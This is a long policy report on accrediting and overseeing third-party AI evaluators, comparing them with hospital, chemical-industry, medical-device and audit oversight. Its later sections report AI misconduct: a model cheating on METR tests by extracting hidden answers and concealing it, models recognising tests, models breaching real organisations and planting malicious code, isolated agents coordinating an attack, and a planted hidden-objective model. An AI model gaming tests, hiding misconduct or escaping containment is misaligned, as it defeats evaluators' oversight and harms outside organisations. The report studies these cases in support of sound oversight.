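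Accreditors seldom denied a hospital accreditation. In fiscal year 2021, they reported 1,186 hospital inspections and 21 denials. This may be partly because hospitals prepare for inspections, but CMS found that accreditors sometimes recorded serious deficiencies as minor ones, which would reduce the number of denials. Accreditors also have a commercial reason to be lenient. NCHR, an American health research and advocacy group, objects that they sell consulting to the kinds of facility they accredit.

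For many years the government had little power over the Joint Commission, the dominant accreditor. Congress had written the Joint Commission's special status into law and didn't remove it until 2008, and GAO described CMS's authority over it as limited. The repeat inspections grew from 90 in 2007 to 315 in 2019 across all types of facility. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and CMS carried out none in fiscal year 2021.

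CMS has tried a replacement, in which observers accompany the accreditor's inspectors and score their work. It tested this 30 times in fiscal year 2019 and resumed an improved version in 2024. Observation is less of a burden on the hospital, which undergoes only one inspection, and an observer can see why an inspector missed something. But the inspectors know someone is watching, and the Barnett result is a reason to doubt that they will behave the same way on other days.

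### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside checkers. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the whole industry fell. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

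The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. A member had to work at reducing waste, for example, but could choose how much to cut, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year. At the time of the main study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

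The second finding is less secure than the first. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms, although that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did no good. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

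The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association that published only its members' progress could have claimed success. The industry still publishes figures of this kind. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but doesn't compare it with non-members' results.

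From 2005, the association required members to obtain certification from an outside body, the reform that critics of self-assessment usually ask for. Two studies compared members' plants with others before and after the change. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no such effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

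Neither study was an experiment, and both could have missed a small benefit, particularly a reduction in accidents, which are rare. But the result makes sense because the certifiers audited the company's management system, and a company can have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. The same could be true of an AI developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

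### The PIP breast implants

At least 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had European approval to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for implants.

PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German company acting as a notified body, the kind of institution that the EU's AI Act also uses for some high-risk systems. European rules required TÜV to examine the design file for the implants, audit PIP's quality system and inspect the company periodically. The rules allowed unannounced visits but didn't require them. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or looked through the company's business records. PIP's staff hid the evidence before TÜV's inspectors arrived. French health inspectors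 discovered the fraud in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured.

A German patient sued TÜV, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The patient lost her case in Germany that June. In France, however, the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. PIP's founder had by then been sentenced to four years in prison for fraud.

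The European ruling left certifiers with an incentive not to look for evidence of fraud, because finding it would oblige them to investigate. The EU has since changed the rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

PIP is a single, extreme case, so it can't show how often certifiers miss fraud, but it shows how a competent certifier could follow the written procedure and learn nothing about the product. An AI evaluator that accepts a developer's word about which model it is testing can fail in the same way. The nearest equivalent of PIP's invoices would be the developer's records of training runs and deployments, which evaluators with basic access rarely see.

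### Random inspections of Californian workplaces

The evidence for surprise government inspections is better. California's workplace safety agency inspects randomly chosen businesses in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't inspected, using data from 1996 to 2006. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections hurt firms' sales, employment or chances of survival.

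The analysis is a little weaker than that of a clinical trial, to which Levine likened it. The agency randomly chose which firms to inspect, but the researchers didn't know the full pool it had chosen from, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. For that reason, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review with the same title as the study, rates the causal evidence as "moderate". It also notes that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes other explanations less likely.

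The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims, so an employer that discouraged claims after an inspection would have looked safer than it was. Costs fell more than injuries did, which counts somewhat against this, because a minor injury is easier to hide than an expensive one.

These inspectors worked for the state and could order changes and impose fines. The study is therefore good evidence for random inspection backed by penalties, but only indirect evidence about private evaluators.

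### Inspecting financial auditors

The closest precedent for supervising AI evaluators is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Before then, American accounting firms reviewed one another, much as accreditation bodies still do.

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects those with fewer at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the working papers and question the auditors. The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, without which the firm can't audit companies listed in the United States. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the PCAOB, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

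Researchers can't easily compare inspected American auditors with uninspected ones, because the law covers them all. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB couldn't inspect because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The evidence is correlational, since countries that shut out American inspectors probably differ in other ways, but all three results are consistent with inspection improving audits.

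Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that inspections began to affect at different times. Once inspections affected a company, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This measures investors' trust, not the accuracy of the accounts, although investors have good reason to be careful because they can lose money by trusting bad accounts.

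Inspection has not made auditing reliable. The PCAOB's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, though the rate across all audits is probably lower because inspectors look for risky ones. Former PCAOB employees also helped staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff improved those files in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Staff also move between AI developers, evaluators and government institutes, so an AI inspector would have to guard its inspection plans at least as carefully as the PCAOB must.

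### What the better cases have in common

The pollution auditors in Gujarat, the Californian workplaces and the accounting firms all faced inspectors who could examine something they hadn't had time to prepare. The inspectors checked the underlying evidence, such as chimney gases, machinery or working papers, and a bad result cost somebody money or business. By contrast, TÜV's inspectors gave PIP advance notice of inspections and didn't examine the implants, and Responsible Care's certifiers concentrated on management systems.

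Hospitals are hard to fit to this explanation, because the Joint Commission inspected real wards without warning and the government repeated a sample of its inspections blind. The repeat inspections seem to have had little effect because the accreditor faced no penalty for what they found. In Gujarat, an auditor's pay depended on the back-checks, whereas the American officials collected evidence that accreditors were missing serious problems and continued to grade them on their letters.

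This judgement rests on half a dozen cases, and only the Gujarat study was a randomised experiment. The favourable features also tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much surprise visits would achieve without penalties, or penalties without access. King and Lenox offer some supporting evidence from the nuclear industry, whose self-regulation appears to have worked better than the chemical industry's. The nuclear association has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Unlike the chemical association, it could rely on a regulator with real power.

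### A PCAOB for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body would otherwise be free to work at the speed of a private organisation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent, published studies of audit quality. Those studies could begin without a new law, though AI companies would then be helping to fund the people who assess their auditors.

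Such a body might inspect Larkfield, the invented biosecurity firm, by choosing one of its finished evaluations at short notice. The inspectors would read the full record of questions and answers to check whether Larkfield's report had left out any unfavourable runs. They would have other biologists mark a sample of the answers without seeing the original marks. They would also rerun some of the tests on a saved copy of the same model.

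An overseer checking an AI evaluator's work would need the developer's help. An accounting firm holds most of the evidence for its audit in its own files, but an AI evaluator often has only the outputs it received through restricted access to the model. The developer keeps the model, the usage logs and the records of what changed during the test. An overseer with power over evaluators alone could catch careless grading and selective reporting, but it couldn't confirm that the developer had supplied the right model. The law would have to give it some access to developers as well.

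California's plans do not go this far. A power to suspend auditors or revoke their licences is of little use unless someone regularly examines their work, and SB 813 relies heavily on auditors' annual reports about themselves.

### Findings that expire

An accountant signs off accounts for a year that is over, whereas an AI evaluator describes a system that the developer may change the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They propose periodic deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as a company's governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

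Larkfield might report that a model gave no useful help with a list of dangerous tasks, as long as the developer kept a particular filter on and didn't let the model use laboratory-design software. If the developer added the software, the finding would lapse and the public entry would show this. Larkfield would keep its accreditation, because its staff would be just as competent. But if AI systems changed so much that the old methods no longer worked, the accreditor should also reassess the firm, or at least narrow the scope of its accreditation.

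It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a finding. If every adjustment did, developers would have to repeat an audit costing hundreds of thousands of dollars several times a month, and most would give up on audits or stop reporting small changes. A developer that could decide for itself which changes were important could keep using an old result indefinitely. One compromise would be to rerun a short set of tests after every update and repeat the full evaluation if the answers changed noticeably. The evaluator would have to keep those tests secret and change them often, or the developer could learn to pass them.

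Someone also has to remove the expired claim from public view, or it will stay up, as some TRUSTe seals did even though their reviews never took place. A listing that shows the model version, the date and the current status of each finding would be harder to misuse than a logo.

### Removing an evaluator when there are few

The threat of delisting works only if evaluators believe it. Suppose three firms can test for biological risks, each can manage six evaluations a year, and developers need 16. If the overseer removes one firm, the other two can do only 12, so four models must wait or be released untested. Developers will object to the delay, the public may be less safe for a while, and the overseer will be tempted to give the firm another chance.

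An overseer that needs to keep its evaluators should spend its money on frequent inspections and impose moderate penalties reliably, rather than rely on bigger penalties. Suppose Larkfield could earn an extra $200,000 a year by being lenient, and the overseer had a 10% chance of noticing. A fine would have to exceed $2 million to make leniency unprofitable. That would bankrupt a firm of eight people, so the overseer might never impose it. If the chance of detection were 50%, a fine of just over $400,000 would be enough.

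An accreditor has options between warning an evaluation firm and removing its accreditation. It could bar the person responsible and leave the firm in business, narrow the firm's scope, make it repeat the work at its own expense, or require a second evaluator to countersign its reports for a year. A government institute could take over urgent tests while a firm was suspended. Fines and bars on individuals are routine in accounting.

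Financial auditing offers some evidence that a market can survive losing its weakest members. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the reforms that created the PCAOB, and that they were of lower quality than those that stayed. In May 2024 the SEC permanently suspended the accounting firm BF Borgers, alleging failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. Its clients had to find new auditors, and others were available. AI has far fewer evaluators to spare, and the same policy could remove good firms that can't afford to comply along with bad ones.

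Delisting an evaluator also casts doubt on everything it has already approved. An accountant can usually re-audit old invoices and bank statements, but an AI developer may have retired the model, in which case no one can repeat the test. To make retesting possible, developers would need to keep a copy of every evaluated model, together with the software and safeguards around it, for as long as anyone relied on the result.

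### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Financial auditors work to accounting rules that change slowly and that thousands of people know how to apply. A PCAOB inspector can check whether an auditor collected enough evidence to support the value a company reported for its inventory. Accountants still disagree about valuations and estimates, but they argue from the same rules. An inspector of AI evaluators would often have no agreed standard for how hard an evaluator should have tried to elicit a dangerous capability, so an evaluator accused of doing too little could reasonably object that no required level of effort had been set.

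AI models also change faster than audited companies do. A PCAOB inspection report can come out a year or more after the audit it criticises and still be useful, because the company is probably in the same business. A report on an AI evaluation that took as long would often describe a model that few people still used. It could still reveal a careless evaluator, but it would come too late to protect the model's users.

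AI evaluations are in one respect easier to check than financial audits, because an evaluator can run the same test a thousand times on a saved model and record every answer. Nobody can go back and recount the stock a warehouse held last December. An inspector can therefore verify whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, reported all the results, marked them consistently and disclosed its limits and conflicts, even where experts disagree about what the tests prove. The PCAOB comparison supports starting with those checks, but it gives much less support for revoking a firm's accreditation because the overseer preferred a different test.

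## Can evaluators be accredited while the science of evaluation is unsettled?

An accreditor can check that an evaluator follows its method, but that doesn't make the method good. Critics of accrediting AI evaluators argue that accreditation presupposes methods that have been shown to work, and that AI evaluation has few of these. They say an accreditor could therefore confirm only that evaluators follow a procedure, and the public would wrongly take accreditation as a sign that the evaluators' findings are accurate.

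Crime laboratories have been accredited before all their methods were shown to be reliable. Many in the United States already held accreditation in 2016, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed the methods they used to match evidence to suspects. The council found too little evidence that examiners could reliably match a bullet to a gun. The evidence for fingerprint comparison was stronger, but the council calculated that examiners might declare a false match as often as once in 306 cases based on one study, or once in 18 based on another. It warned that accreditation, proficiency tests and codes of ethics can't replace evidence that a method works.

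In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction between competent work and a valid method to AI auditors. They want a scheme to assess both, but admit that the standards and institutions for doing so don't yet exist.

### What a testing laboratory has to prove

The objection is only partly right about accreditation. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, assessors examine a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and the validity of its results, not just its paperwork, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from the accreditation body IAS.

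A laboratory that invents its own method must show that the method is fit for its intended use. *Method validation*, training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists five ways to do this and recommends using one or more of them. The examples below show each way for a laboratory that measures lead in water and for Larkfield, the fictional biosecurity firm, which asks a model 500 questions about biology.

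| Way to validate a method | Lead in water | Larkfield's 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Test it on a reference whose true value is known | Measure water with a known amount of lead added | Partly possible: use a model trained to have or lack certain knowledge |
| Compare it with another validated method | Measure the same sample with a second technique | Seldom possible, because few validated methods exist |
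| Compare results between laboratories | Send samples of the same water to several laboratories | Possible if the developer gives each evaluator the same model and access |
| Study what influences the result | Vary the temperature, or add other metals | Possible: reword the questions, change the settings, add tools |
| Assess the uncertainty | Report a range around the figure | Possible for the score, but not for the danger it is meant to indicate |

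Larkfield could meet many of the requirements on this list. The standard doesn't require a whole science to be settled, so it doesn't necessarily rule out every AI evaluator. The difficult part is "intended use", because Larkfield could validate the score much more easily than it could validate conclusions about weapons drawn from that score.

ISO/IEC 17025 also has a clause on measurement uncertainty. If a model answers 400 of Larkfield's 500 questions correctly, it scores 80%, and the usual 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about 3.5 percentage points either way. But Larkfield might find that reasonable changes to the wording also move the score, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Combining the two sources of error widens the margin to nearly 9 points. A firm that reported only the smaller margin would mislead its readers, even if its arithmetic were correct.

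Laboratories then have to keep showing that their results are sound. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* describes repeated tests, checks against reference materials, and regular participation in proficiency tests or comparisons with other laboratories. AI evaluators have no regular programme of this kind.

### How good are the existing tests?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of weaknesses in AI tests. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading research conferences that introduced tests, or "benchmarks", for language models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions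 were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, which try to measure qualities such as "harmlessness".

One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. The test would still give much the same score each time it was repeated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that a benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out much of what it claims to cover.

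The review covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk, so specialist evaluators' private tests could be better or worse. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. A benchmark may also be valid even if its creators gave no evidence of validity. Still, an accreditor would need that evidence, and the creators of nearly half of these benchmarks provided none.

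AI auditing is no more settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, found that over 66% of the audits in the literature it covered were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents didn't specify a role for an auditor, whereas outside auditors in American aviation must complete a prescribed training course. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. The evidence for their own framework, which is more than most have, consists of trials on two systems and interviews with six experts.

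### From 11 hours to 270

In June 2026 METR, perhaps the best-known outside evaluator, published an estimate of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others its interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

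The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three describe the same model on the same tasks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When METR excluded the runs that involved cheating, it also lost all its data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

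Each way of scoring cheating has some merit. Counting it as failure makes sense because a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task. But a model that breaks into the marking system has shown a different skill, and it might have been able to do the task honestly. More runs wouldn't settle which scoring is right, because the disagreement is about what the test is supposed to measure.

METR (2026) considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but an accreditor that had validated METR's task suite would have vouched for the part of the work that METR didn't rely on.

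METR's handling of the problem is also the best argument that assessors can recognise competence before the science is settled. METR looked for cheating, published all three estimates and said how little they proved. A weaker evaluator could have missed the cheating or reported only the 11.3-hour estimate. An assessor could tell the two evaluators apart from their records without knowing the model's true time horizon.

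### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently under test than in real use, whereas a water sample contains the same amount of lead in the laboratory as it did in the pipe. Test scenarios are often tidier than real work, with invented company names and a conveniently placed opportunity to misbehave. A model can notice these signs, and it sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably being evaluated.

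When a model recognises a test, the effect on the result depends on what is being tested. If evaluators are looking for bad behaviour, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. If they are measuring a dangerous skill, the model may hold back and score too low. Recognition can also be harmless, since many models would act the same way regardless. But an evaluator who sees good behaviour usually can't tell whether the model would have behaved the same way if it hadn't recognised the test.

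The earlier Bayesian example illustrates the possible damage. In it, a strict evaluator passed 10% of false safety claims, and its pass raised a reader's confidence from 80% to about 97%. Suppose models with a dangerous tendency recognise 80% of tests and behave well in all of them. The evaluator can catch them only in the other 20%, so it now catches 18% of such models (90% of 20%) and passes 82%. Its pass then raises the reader's confidence from 80% to only about 82%. The evaluator's staff, method and conduct have not changed, so an accreditor inspecting them would find nothing wrong.

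Car makers have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but researchers who tested the cars on the road in 2014 found that they polluted more there.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for current AI. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the settings in which a model was tested. But he thinks there is fairly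 strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misconduct, but obviously enough for OpenAI to catch it, which suggests that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If a future model appeared much better behaved, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A scheme that accredits evaluators but leaves them with ordinary access would therefore be accrediting evaluators who can't rule out this kind of danger.

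### Tests that reached real companies

Some failures in 2026 had little to do with validity. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), also describes how one model, Mythos 5, put a malicious software package in a public code library. The package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

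Some of the year's incidents happened in tests that involved the evaluation firm Irregular. Anthropic says the evaluations were misconfigured, which puts the fault in how the tests were set up but doesn't establish who should have noticed. When a developer and an outside firm run a test together, one may build the simulated network and the other connect it to the model, and each may assume the other has checked that the network is sealed off.

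The attack on Hugging Face in July began in a hacking evaluation of OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI attributed the attack to those agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. A scheme that accredits only outside evaluators wouldn't cover a test that a developer runs itself.

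Accreditation might not have caught the faults in the tests it does cover. A proficiency test probably wouldn't have, because a team could find every planted weakness in a practice network and get full marks while the network was still connected to the internet. A document review would also miss the connection if the documents said the network was isolated. ISO/IEC 17025 has a clause on handling test items, but it is written for laboratories whose test items don't attack outside computers.

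The practical check most likely to have worked is for an assessor to watch the team set up a test, try to reach an outside address from inside it, and ask who gets an alert if the attempt succeeds. LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* also lists a clause in the standard on what a laboratory does about work that has gone wrong. An assessor could use that clause to ask for logs of past tests and look for traffic that shouldn't be there. Some of the tests dated from April and the disclosure came at the end of July, so a review of the logs in May or June might have found such traffic.

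An accreditor would have needed to think of this before the incidents, and might not have. Brundage and colleagues had named Irregular in January as an example of the field's specialists, so a scheme open at the time might well have accredited it. Biologists have separate rules for the safety of a laboratory and the accuracy of its results. AI evaluators who test hacking skills could use the same arrangement. Its absence has harmed evaluators as well as the organisations attacked: Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations.

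### Cases with known answers

Supporters of accreditation have a good argument that evaluators can be judged before the science is settled, because an examiner can plant a known answer in a test and check whether the evaluator finds it.

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a model they had deliberately given a hidden goal, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a second model that scores its answers, and the scores can be wrong. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents claiming that such scoring models had 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences and not to admit doing so. The model also exploited preferences from the documents that it had never been trained to satisfy, which suggested that it had acquired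 a general goal of getting high scores, including by exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

Four teams that didn't know the objective then had up to three days to find it. Three succeeded. They had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they searched the data, questioned the model and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed.

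This looks much like a proficiency test, and it produced a clear result without requiring agreement on how to measure safety. But the fourth team may have been as skilled as the others, and failing it would then have penalized it for its access. Most outside evaluators have similar access to that team's. An examiner should therefore give all candidates the same access and state what access the credential assumes.

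The teams also knew that there was something to find, which evaluators ordinarily don't know. An evaluator that reported a hidden objective in every model would have scored perfectly in this experiment. A fair test would include some models without hidden objectives, so that the examiner could count false alarms.

One planted model isn't enough, either. In the earlier example, strict evaluators caught 90% of false claims and lax ones caught 30%, so a lax evaluator would have a 30% chance of passing a test with one planted model. If the examiner uses ten and sets the pass mark at seven, a lax evaluator has only about a 1% chance of passing, and a strict one about 99%. But ten models with different hidden flaws would be expensive to make, and the examiner would have to keep replacing them because evaluators talk to one another.

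Kalkar and colleagues propose planting test cases in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do with their examiners. They want accredited providers to run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers of proficiency tests. This would show whether an evaluator works as carefully in routine work as it does when it knows it is being tested. Developers would have to cooperate by presenting a doctored model as a real one.

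For search tasks, a proficiency test also provides some evidence about the method. A technique that repeatedly finds objectives researchers have planted in a model has passed the kind of check a chemist makes with a known sample. But it could still miss an objective that arose by accident, which might be vaguer or spread differently through the model.

Some evaluations can't be checked against a reference model with a known answer. For example, nobody can prepare a model known to help a novice build a biological weapon, because confirming that it does would require letting novices try. An examiner can still check that Larkfield's staff mark answers correctly and notice when a model is deliberately underperforming. Separate research, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, must test whether high marks on 500 questions indicate real danger.

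### Comparing one laboratory with another

When no true value is known, laboratories can at least test the same thing and compare results. Governments' AI safety institutes have begun to do this through an international network. In the first exercise, in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on its abilities in several languages, and on whether it made up information missing from a text it was given. They reported that very small differences in method could change the results. A larger group tested AI agents in 2025, in the exercise where Kenyan researchers wrote tasks but did not run any of the models.

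Comparing evaluators' results on the same test is useful in the way that a first comparison between chemistry laboratories is. If two institutes give the same model the same questions and get different scores, at least one has made a choice that affects the score and that its report may not mention. They can then trace the difference to, say, the wording of the instructions or the number of attempts allowed, and agree on a standard set-up. An accreditor could require each evaluator to take part in such comparisons and explain any result far from the others'.

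However, agreement between institutes is weaker evidence than a correct answer. Institutes that share questions will miss the same problems, and a model that recognises one institute's test will probably recognise the others'. Public institutes have also used the exercises so far to improve their methods together, and none stood to lose a credential by doing badly. Private evaluators competing for clients might be less frank about their differences.

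### Rules that can't wait for the science

Some accreditation requirements don't depend on settled science. For example, an accreditor can check the terms an evaluator worked under and whether its report includes the unfavourable runs.

Information of this kind can change how a reader judges a result. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but it got four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, which says that at least 20 business days are often necessary, and explained that it had narrowed its assessment. Anyone who learns this, as NPR's listeners did, can give a reassuring finding less weight without judging whether SecureBio's questions are valid. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a longer checklist that includes how the auditors were chosen,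 what documents they saw, and whether the developer had paid them before.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was unusually frank about the terms of the evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two sides understood informally that this review was to protect secrets, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. An accreditation rule could require a contract without such a veto, which would have protected METR better than an informal understanding.

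Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators should have to say when no reliable method exists for answering a question they are asked, a rule that suits an immature science particularly well. They would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law restricts financial auditors. Some of the organisations behind the paper work in AI evaluation and could gain from a larger market for it, but these rules would cost such organisations money.

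An evaluator can obey every rule on conduct and still get the wrong answer. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed agreed practices for years but polluted no less than their competitors. A scheme that checks only conduct should therefore make that clear in the name of its credential, for example "meets the rules on independence and reporting" rather than "accredited AI safety evaluator", although evaluators will prefer the second for marketing.

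### Is it too early?

The dispute over timing reached the California Senate in July 2025, when it considered AB 1405, the bill that created the registry of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called the existing auditing ecosystem "immature". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill quotes the group as saying that the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called it "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary with a disclaimer that it may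 contain errors.

Both groups represent companies that might have to be audited, and the Business Software Alliance suggested impact assessments instead, which companies can carry out themselves. Their description of the field was still accurate. The version of the bill then before the Senate required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", and it is hard to see which practices would have qualified.

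But the objection is much stronger against requiring audits than against registering the people who do them. A supporter told the committee that the bill didn't require anyone to have an AI system audited. Developers were already hiring evaluators and quoting their findings, and would have continued if the bill had failed. Waiting for standards would have left the public knowing less about those evaluators. The Chamber's better point is that people may mistake a place on a state list for a mark of quality, despite the law's no-endorsement notice.

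The British government weighed up the same problem and decided to postpone accreditation of the evaluators themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, considered three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems:

- certifying or registering individual professionals
- certifying the processes that firms use, such as a particular kind of bias audit
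- accrediting the firms

It chose the first for the near term. It said that certifying processes might imply consensus "where it does not exist" and would make it harder for firms to update their methods as practice improved. Certifying processes could also shut out small firms. In cybersecurity, certification under one well-known scheme took six months to a year on average, and many companies gave up because of the cost. Accrediting firms would be difficult because their services vary so much and there were too few standards to accredit them against.

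These are sound reasons, but they also apply to the government's preferred option, because an examiner who certifies individuals has to decide which methods a competent person should know. The roadmap partly acknowledges this. It says that setting up a regulated profession immediately could be premature, and it starts with a code of ethics and a list of skills.

Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium for an initial term of one year. BCS, a professional body for computing, leads it, and the national accreditor, UKAS, is a member. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists three tasks for the consortium: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that evaluators need from developers. In September all three were still under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), and the field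 had no professional body to set and uphold standards.

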